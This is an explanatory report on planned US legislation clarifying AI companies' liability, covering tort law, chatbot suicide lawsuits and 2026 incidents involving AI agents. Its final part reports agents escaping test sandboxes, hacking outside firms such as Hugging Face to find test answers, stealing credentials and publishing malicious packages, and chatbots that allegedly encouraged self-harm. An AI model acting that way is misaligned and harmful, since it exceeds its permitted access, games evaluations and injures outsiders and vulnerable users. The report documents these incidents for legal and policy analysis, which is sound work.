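# Democratic plans to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, after the 2026 midterms

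## What Democrats announced and how liability works in American law

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and within days they said they would introduce bills clarifying when AI companies are liable for harm their products cause. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying money (damages) to whoever suffered it. American courts have long applied it to cars, drugs and machinery, but they have little experience applying it to AI systems, and the least with AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or making purchases. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays when an agent does damage, or how careful the company that built it has to be.

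The new Congress first meets in January 2027, so it has no bills yet. The only evidence of what Democrats intend is a few statements made since the election and the drafts and bills that members published before it.

### Who committed to what

Reuters first reported the plans on 6 November, in a story that Claims Journal ran as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). It attributed them to lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates as a group. These sources described bills to shield consumers from electricity costs that data centers push up, bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems, and bills on liability. Reuters did not report which sources had brought up liability, which matters because advocates cannot introduce legislation.

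Reuters reported nothing from the senior Democrats in its story about who should pay for harm caused by AI. Chuck Schumer of New York, the likely next Senate majority leader, named energy costs as one of his priorities. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations" that would still foster innovation. Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency to police the technology.

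The only definite commitment is from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a leading Democratic voice on AI policy. Her deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, said that she would pursue legislation making clear that companies can be held responsible when AI systems act in harmful ways. The general plan is to clarify when companies are liable, which would require a bill to distinguish cases where they are liable from cases where they are not, while a bill establishing that they can be liable might only remove an excuse. Both wordings are a reporter's paraphrase, though, so the difference between them is weak evidence of what Democrats intend.

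Neither wording specifies a legal theory either. A day later Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, recast the Reuters report as news of a bill defining which product liability laws AI labs must follow. Reuters had not mentioned product liability, a branch of law that the next part of this section explains, so this was Wilkins's inference. Some Democrats may well choose that route, but the announcement leaves others open.

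Trahan had published a discussion draft (bill text that a member releases for comment before introducing it) a month earlier. According to her press release of 7 October, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described it as an attempt to clarify AI developers' liability and make it easier for outsiders to sue them. Grubar was most likely talking about this draft or a successor, but Reuters did not report that he named it.

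On 1 December Trahan returned to the subject in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan 2026), writing that Americans expect to be told who answers for it when an agent "acts on its own and hurts them". This is narrower than Grubar's version, since plenty of AI systems do harm without acting on their own, as when a chatbot answers a question with dangerous advice. She raised the point alongside worries about AI-enabled attacks and jobs. When she turned to what Congress should do "most immediately", she discussed the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic-risk bill that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in the summer and that she is now revising. Liability is on her agenda, but safety testing appears to come before it.

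As of 5 December 2026, there is no sign that any member of Congress has introduced a liability bill since the election, or that any committee has scheduled one. This is mostly because a bill introduced now would lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in a few weeks. Technology shares had already fallen sharply on 5 November, partly because investors expected the new Congress to slow AI development. Any liability bill is unlikely to become law while President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, can veto it.

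### Torts and negligence

The dispute is mostly about torts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* defines a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, that injures someone and entitles that person to sue for damages. The state prosecutes crimes such as burglary, but in a tort case the injured person sues, as when a homeowner sues a builder whose scaffolding fell through the roof. The legal ground for suing is called a cause of action, and without one a court will dismiss the case however bad the harm was.

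The Congressional Research Service, which writes legal and policy briefs for members of Congress, gives at least three purposes for tort law in its *Introduction to Tort Law*: compensating people injured by wrongful conduct, deterring that conduct, and sometimes punishing it. Arguments about AI liability rely heavily on deterrence. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for the risk and build protections before it releases a product.

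Negligence, the ordinary tort, is a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was real damage. All four elements are present if a supermarket leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The supermarket owes a duty of care to the people it invites in, it breached that duty by leaving the oil there for hours, the oil caused the fall, and the broken wrist is the damage. The claim fails if any element is missing, so a customer who slips but isn't hurt has no claim for negligence.

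Causation requires the breach to be both an actual and a proximate cause of the injury. The breach is an actual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause, roughly, if the injury was a foreseeable result and nothing too remote or strange came in between.

Each element becomes harder to judge when the defendant built an AI model. It is debatable whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger who never used its product. Breach is also debatable because a court has to compare the developer's conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Causation is harder to judge because the harm usually also depends on the choices of whoever instructed the system. As for damage, courts readily compensate physical injuries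 and property damage but are warier of purely financial losses, which software agents often cause when they go wrong.

The opacity of AI models makes fault harder to prove, though perhaps less so than people assume. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that a court does not always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court may reasonably infer fault from that fact alone. That inference is easy because everyone knows what a red light requires, but it is harder when an agent has a loosely worded task and there is no settled rule for how it should carry it out.

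### Recklessness, strict liability and liability for others

Negligence sits between two other standards. One is recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk. A driver who takes a car down a mountain road knowing that its brakes are failing is reckless, while a careless driver who never noticed the problem is only negligent. Recklessness is harder to prove because it depends on what the defendant knew. Against a company, proving it generally takes internal evidence, such as a test report that managers read and set aside. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chose this standard for a bill on hacking by AI agents. He announced in late September that he wanted AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

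Strict liability applies no matter how careful someone was. If a tiger mauls a neighbor, its keeper has to pay for the injuries, however strong the cage was. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* treats strict liability and negligence as the two basic standards of American tort law, and under strict liability the injurer bears the victim's losses regardless of fault or intent. The neighbor still has to prove that they were injured and that this tiger did it, but the court doesn't have to decide what a reasonable keeper would have done, a question that takes up much of a negligence trial.

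Calo considers it unlikely that courts would put AI companies in this category under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at Hawley's hearing on 30 September to adopt strict liability for AI developers by statute.

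Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective goods. If bad wiring in a new toaster sets fire to a kitchen, the owner can sue the company that made it. The defect can be in the design, in the manufacture of one particular item, or in a missing warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes liability for injury to the person or property of a buyer "or third party", so a neighbor whose wall burned can also sue. Courts made such claims much easier from the 1960s on, mainly by adopting strict liability. One of their reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019), was that a business is often better able than an injured consumer to bear the loss or insure against it. From the 1980s, many state legislatures responded by limiting what injured people could recover.

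Product liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects, where the maker can be liable however careful it was. For design and warnings, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative was available, which is close to a negligence test. Product liability also applies only to products, and it is unsettled whether software is one. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would settle this for AI by classifying AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, the press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office announcing the bill, lists that classification first among the bill's effects.

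A person or company can also be liable for what somebody else did, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If an employee negligently crashes the company car on company business, the employer may have to pay; if the crash happens on a private weekend trip, the employer ordinarily does not. AI agents work on someone's behalf much as employees do, but an employer is liable only for a *tort* by the employee, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. American law does not treat an AI agent as a person with duties, so the agent has no duty to breach and, strictly speaking, commits no tort for which its principal could be liable. The injured person has to find a human or a company that was itself at fault, and sometimes there may be none. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do what would be a crime if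 a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) quotes the remark from Bloomberg's reporting in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

### Developer, deployer, user, third party

AI usually involves more parties than an ordinary product does, and the bills depend on telling them apart. The Fulcrum describes developers as the companies that build and train the underlying model, deployers as the businesses that buy and use AI to make real decisions, and users as the individuals who interact with the system or act on its results. A third party is someone the system harms who neither made nor used it. When an employer buys a screening tool and a recruiter follows its biased recommendation, the employer is the deployer, the recruiter is the user and the rejected applicant is the third party. Each bill has its own definitions, which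 do not always match these.

Axios described an incident in Australia that shows how the roles work when an AI system acts on its own. A man wanted a place in a gym class that was already full and told his AI agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took the place away from another customer. The man is the user, and he did not ask the agent to hack anything. The other customer and the business that uses the booking system are third parties. The company that built the model is the developer, and if another firm packaged the model as an assistant, that firm is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT on its own website.

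Axios adds to the chain the cloud provider that runs the model and the company that customizes it. It also asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, which anybody may download and alter, and the agent then harms another company. Lior thinks the leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while firms that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their own choices contributed to the harm. The law has not settled how to divide responsibility. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

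A user or deployer normally has a contract with the company that supplies the system, and the contract can divide up the risk in advance, often in the supplier's favor. A third party, such as the other gym customer, never agreed to any terms with whoever built the agent. For people in that position, tort law is usually the main way to recover compensation.

### What "clarify" can mean

Most of the law described so far comes from judges. American tort law grew out of common law, in which courts develop rules case by case, and it is almost exclusively state law. Courts in Ohio and Texas can therefore answer the same question about AI differently, and a state where nobody has yet sued may have no answer. Legislatures can also set liability rules by statute. Congress has done so a number of times, and it can choose to override state law, which lawyers call preemption.

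A federal statute that "clarifies" liability might confirm, extend or limit existing law.

A confirming statute would declare that ordinary tort law covers AI companies, including when a system did something nobody told it to do. Grubar's description of Trahan's plans readily fits this kind of statute. Such a law would save time, because injured people would no longer have to win the argument that tort law applies in one state after another before a court looked at what the company did. It might seem redundant to someone who shares Ohm's faith in the common law, which he called "flexible and adaptable enough" to take on new situations. He told the senators that state tort law could already serve as a basis for holding AI companies accountable.

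Extending liability means giving people a claim that they lack now, or reducing what they have to prove. The obvious target is Weil's case of an AI agent that does damage for which nobody is liable. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would extend liability because, according to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even when they had taken reasonable care. This goes somewhat beyond clarification, since it would replace the standard that Calo expects courts to apply with a stricter one.

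Clarifying liability can also mean reducing it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a safe harbor, which protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. PYMNTS reported that developers could claim it only where licensed professionals such as physicians and lawyers use their products, and only after publishing key design specifications and a model card (a summary of what a model is and how it performs). The rule would be clear to developers and patients, but patients could no longer sue the developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary tort liability, because companies receive it in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

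A proposal's main clause does not always show which of these it would do, because people disagree about what the law already is. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI providers, argues that existing product liability and consumer-protection law can address much of the harm. On that view, a statute classifying AI systems as products mostly confirms what plaintiffs could already have established. A company that says its model is a service would see the same statute as a large extension of the law. It is also unclear whether Hawley's recklessness standard would add to state law or preempt it. If it adds to state law, injured people gain a federal claim and keep their negligence claims. If it preempts state law, they lose their negligence claims and gain one that requires proof of what the company knew.

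## Lawsuits over chatbots that harmed their users

Lawsuits are already testing Clarkson's view that existing law can address much of the harm. Since 2024, AI chatbot users and the families of users who died have sued the companies behind the chatbots over suicides, self-harm and delusions. Many of these users were minors. Nearly all the claims rest on ordinary state tort law, so the suits show what an injured user can do before Congress clarifies liability. They have led to a handful of rulings on preliminary motions and several settlements, but apparently no jury verdict.

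### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had been using Character.AI, an app where people message chatbots that play fictional figures, celebrities or characters that users invent.

Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts the facts Garcia alleged. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and was addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which replied in romantic and sexual terms, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without one of them. He quit the school basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.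 In late February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and died by suicide.

Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two had worked on a conversational model. According to the complaint, Google declined to release that model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left and started Character Technologies, and in August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired them. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

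In May 2025 Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI harmed Sewell or whether Google knew it might.

The most influential part of the order is about whether the app is a product. Florida law has no fixed definition of a product, so Conway looked at how other courts had handled software. She relied partly on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, alleging that its app had distracted the driver. The trial judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any ideas it expressed. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned words, such as the sexual conversations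 and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering, all of which concerned its design. The District Court held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

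Conway put Sewell's case on the plaintiff's side of that line even though the harm came through conversations, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". If other judges accept this reasoning, many chatbot cases could survive a motion to dismiss, because a plaintiff can nearly always name a missing safeguard that would have stopped the conversation.

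Other claims also went forward, including those for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had alleged no offensive physical contact and the defendants' conduct, even if outrageous, was directed at Sewell while Garcia, his mother, was not there. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, on the theory that warnings from Google employees in 2021 suggested the company knew the product was defective. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman objected that the court could not consider at this stage what Google had done since 2021 to fix the problem. The objection is a fair reason to treat such a ruling as weak evidence against Google, though the same rule applies to every defendant.

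While her case was pending, Garcia (2025) submitted written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, with the company's motion to dismiss as an exhibit. She criticized specific design choices, including a memory feature that she said captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The same day, a second mother gave up her anonymity to speak about her teenage son, who has autism and had downloaded Character.AI in 2023. In testimony that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published, she described what happened to him as online grooming and psychological abuse. Cases like theirs helped prompt the AI LEAD Act.

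Garcia's suit ended without a trial. The defendants agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time. Nolan described the agreements as settlements "in principle" in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), and ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The families may have received a good deal of money, but the settlements did not establish fault or set a precedent that the next family to sue could cite.

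### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, and that the chatbot had encouraged and even instructed him in self-harm by the time he died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT is a general assistant that people use for things like homework and recipes, so the Raines could not argue, as Garcia had, that the product was built around imaginary relationships.

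The Raines' main theory is strict product liability. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal. Under this test, they would not have to show that OpenAI had been careless.

In November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. Both sides draw on the same chat history, and no court has yet decided which account is right.

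The case was then coordinated with others, a procedure that puts similar cases from different counties before one judge. Seven other plaintiffs or families suing OpenAI in California had asked for this, and Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for twelve cases on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, which may be why the Raines, who had sued first, opposed coordination.

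The plaintiffs' lawyers had told San Francisco Superior Court that the cases alleged the same defects in ChatGPT: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and constant availability. Of the seven plaintiffs or families who asked for coordination, four lost a relative and three sued over psychological harm they say they suffered themselves.

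In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the coordinated cases, appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI. This is an early step, and Raine still appears to be in pretrial, with no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused Adam's death.

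### The suits of 2026

More plaintiffs sued OpenAI throughout the year. A Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported. A man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

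Three suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on 16 October seem designed to counter OpenAI's defense in Raine. The first concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT, many of them philosophical. His family's lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If this is true, OpenAI could not point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts, as it does with Adam Raine. In the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. These accounts all come from the plaintiffs' side. The lawyers expect the three cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

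Other suits are about bad medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported that a Florida pastor says the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These claims do not depend on emotional attachment. They may fit Conway's ruling less well because they allege that the chatbot's information was wrong, and courts have been least willing to call information a product.

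In a suit against Google reported in the week of the midterms, a North Carolina couple say that the company's AI model, Gemini, drove their 13-year-old daughter into a mental-health crisis on a school-issued computer. According to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers at EdTech Law Center, AI Mode appeared in Emma's Google search one day without her looking for a chatbot. She began using it heavily in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The complaint alleges that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, coached her to hide her distress, and never alerted her parents or the school. It also alleges that Google's executives knew the model released that December was the most dangerous yet and rushed it out to gain on competitors.

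Emma survived, and she is suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and other torts, though her allegations are so far unproven. She also has a claim that Garcia and the Raines did not have, under a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) called the suit the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI built into its Chromebook laptops. It reported that the parents filed in a California court on Monday 2 November. By Wednesday the case had moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. A school that hands out the computers is arguably a deployer, so Google could try to blame the school.

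Courts have made few rulings in the newer cases, mostly procedural ones. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. OpenAI had argued that a similar case was already under way in state court, but Courthouse News reported that Seeborg doubted the state case would resolve the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

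### How courts have treated the defenses

The argument that a chatbot is a service matters because a company that provides a service normally has to pay only if it was negligent. Judges had long refused to treat words and ideas as products, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited several such cases. In one, a court rejected a product claim from a woman who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. Judges have disagreed about how to treat social media. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal judge in the same state let product claims go ahead over particular functions of several platforms.

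Conway's distinction between design and words is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters a user into dependence, because the flattery reaches the user as words. One of the coordinated cases concerns Zane Shamblin. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, he told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it replied with what reads as a farewell. His family can argue that OpenAI designed a system to affirm its users even then, while OpenAI can argue that the family is suing over a message. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one a court adopts could decide whether strict liability applies.

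Character Technologies relied most heavily on the First Amendment. Its motion, as recounted by AEI, a Washington think tank, argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech in the media, even where a minor had died by suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The District Court agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But Conway asked why words strung together by a language model are speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a decision made by a language model still expresses any person's choice. Conway concluded that she was "not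 prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

She left open whether it was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. She faulted the company's reasoning, so another company might do better with a fuller argument. But a company that won that point might still lose the case. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, noted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the Constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

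Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the law that lets websites host users' posts without being liable for them, has played little part in these cases. It covers content that somebody else provided. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, which makes the defense look weak, although a company could argue that the model only responds to users' prompts and reworks text that other people wrote. The defendants in Garcia did not make Section 230 one of their main arguments, and Conway's order did not decide whether it applied. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, wrote that the defense does not apply to AI companies in wrongful-death cases, which is a plausible reading of the statute but not a court's ruling.

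The last defense is that the user's own act, not the chatbot, legally caused the harm. Under Florida law, a person is ordinarily not liable for another's suicide unless they had a special duty to prevent it, such as a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had custody of her son. The District Court found a duty on other grounds. Florida law requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others to take precautions, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risk when they released the app. This let the negligence claim proceed, but she would still have had to prove at trial that the app caused her son's death.

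OpenAI's answer in Raine is the fullest version of the causation defense so far. Its weakness is that someone who is already vulnerable can still be harmed by another's carelessness. Some of the evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts comes from what he told ChatGPT, so those messages are evidence of another cause but also of a foreseeable danger. A jury would have to weigh them against the more than 100 times that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot told him to get help.

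### What the appeals courts have left open

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, whether Section 230 covers it, or when a user's suicide relieves the developer of liability. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the San Francisco Superior Court for coordination, they told it that there was a "paucity of appellate authority". Garcia might have led to an appellate ruling, but a defendant in federal court generally has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the case then settled. Conway's order does not bind other judges. In California, the First Appellate District may be the first to rule on these questions, because Murphy designated it to review the coordinated cases.

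Juries have shown some willingness to blame technology companies for harm to minors. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) noted March verdicts against prominent social media companies in state courts in New Mexico and California. Those companies' platforms mostly carry other people's posts, so the verdicts are limited evidence of how a jury would treat a company whose chatbot wrote the harmful messages.

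Congress could settle some of these questions without waiting for the courts. It could declare AI systems to be products, as the AI LEAD Act would. It could also amend Section 230 to treat a model's output as the company's own, and set a rule for causation. But Congress cannot override the First Amendment, so a company sued under a new federal statute could still argue that its chatbot's words are protected speech.

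## AI agents that damaged outsiders, and what those outsiders can sue for now

The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases either used the product they say harmed them or lost a relative who did. In 2026, AI agents also harmed organizations that had not used them. Agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other companies' computer systems, mostly while the developers or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. The owners had not agreed to take part in any test, and most had no known dealings with the developer.

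### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models on its site. At the time of the disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data, and it did not know whose model was responsible.

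On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents got out of that environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards, and a research prototype that it never meant to release.

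OpenAI's August technical report gives a fuller account of the damage. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied rows from private datasets and a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI had said in a 28 July update that the agents also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that in two of them they only read what was there.

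OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program that helps security teams use its models for defense. Its July statement mentions no payment and no lawsuit, though it would have been early for either. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he "strongly believed there was no malicious intent", according to The Record.

### Anthropic, Google and the government websites

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organizations, which it did not name. The earliest incidents dated from April.

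The worst damage was to a company that happened to have the same name as an exercise's fictional target. Over four runs, Claude took credentials from the company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. At the last organization, the model took control of an internet-facing application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

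Anthropic notified the organizations on 27 July. It reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and said it was helping them repair the damage. Like OpenAI, it mentioned no payment or lawsuit.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, in which an Anthropic model took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the model had been given internet access on purpose. On 10 September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case of its own.

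The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-September that Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May, and Google then confirmed it. An outside firm called Irregular was running the cybersecurity test, and Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Irregular had also supplied the test environment in the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July. Google had until then been one of the only AI labs with no publicly known security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). A week later, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, most of which presumably harmed nobody.

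On 8 October, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and that an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic confirmed several incidents in a report on 9 October but did not identify the systems affected.

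That day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said it expected Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organizations and to any Americans who had been harmed. It told all AI companies that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. Victims cannot enforce the statement in court, so they have to bring a civil suit to get money from a developer that will not pay voluntarily.

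### Choosing a claim

If the company that shared its name with Anthropic's fictional target sued in California, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are based, several claims that might seem natural would fit its case badly.

Product liability mainly covers products that someone has sold or distributed, so it is hard to apply to Anthropic, which was running the model itself in a test when the harm occurred. It is even harder for Hugging Face to use, because the model that did most of the damage there was a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. Victims as well as prosecutors can bring cases under the federal hacking statute, but it requires intentional access, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meant its agents to break into anyone's systems. Trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with another person's belongings, raises the same problem of intent. Vicarious liability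 also fails, because an AI agent cannot itself commit a tort.

This leaves negligence. The company would argue that people at Anthropic set up and supervised the test carelessly, so Anthropic itself was at fault and the agent was only its means of causing harm.

Hugging Face may also have a contract claim that a stranger to OpenAI would lack, because OpenAI was its customer and customers normally accept terms of use. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

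### Does a developer owe a duty to a stranger?

California's civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, even if they had no contract or earlier relationship with the injured person. A driver, for example, owes a duty of care to every pedestrian. Courts make exceptions, mostly where the defendant only failed to stop someone else from doing harm, or where liability could spread without limit.

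Outsiders harmed in the testing incidents have an easier case under this rule. When a customer's agent causes harm, the developer can argue that the customer chose the task and that the developer had no duty to control the customer. In the tests, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the tasks themselves, told their models to hack, and removed the safeguards that their customers get.

When Ben Hayum told Eastland that responsibility remains unsettled, he meant users' responsibility as well as developers'. How to divide it between them barely matters when the developer is also the user. Whether the developer has a duty is still disputed, but a company that runs a hacking agent on its own machines would find it harder to deny one than a company that sold a general assistant to the public. Hayum's doubt therefore applies most to agents used by customers, like the one that allegedly hacked the Australian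 gym's booking system.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

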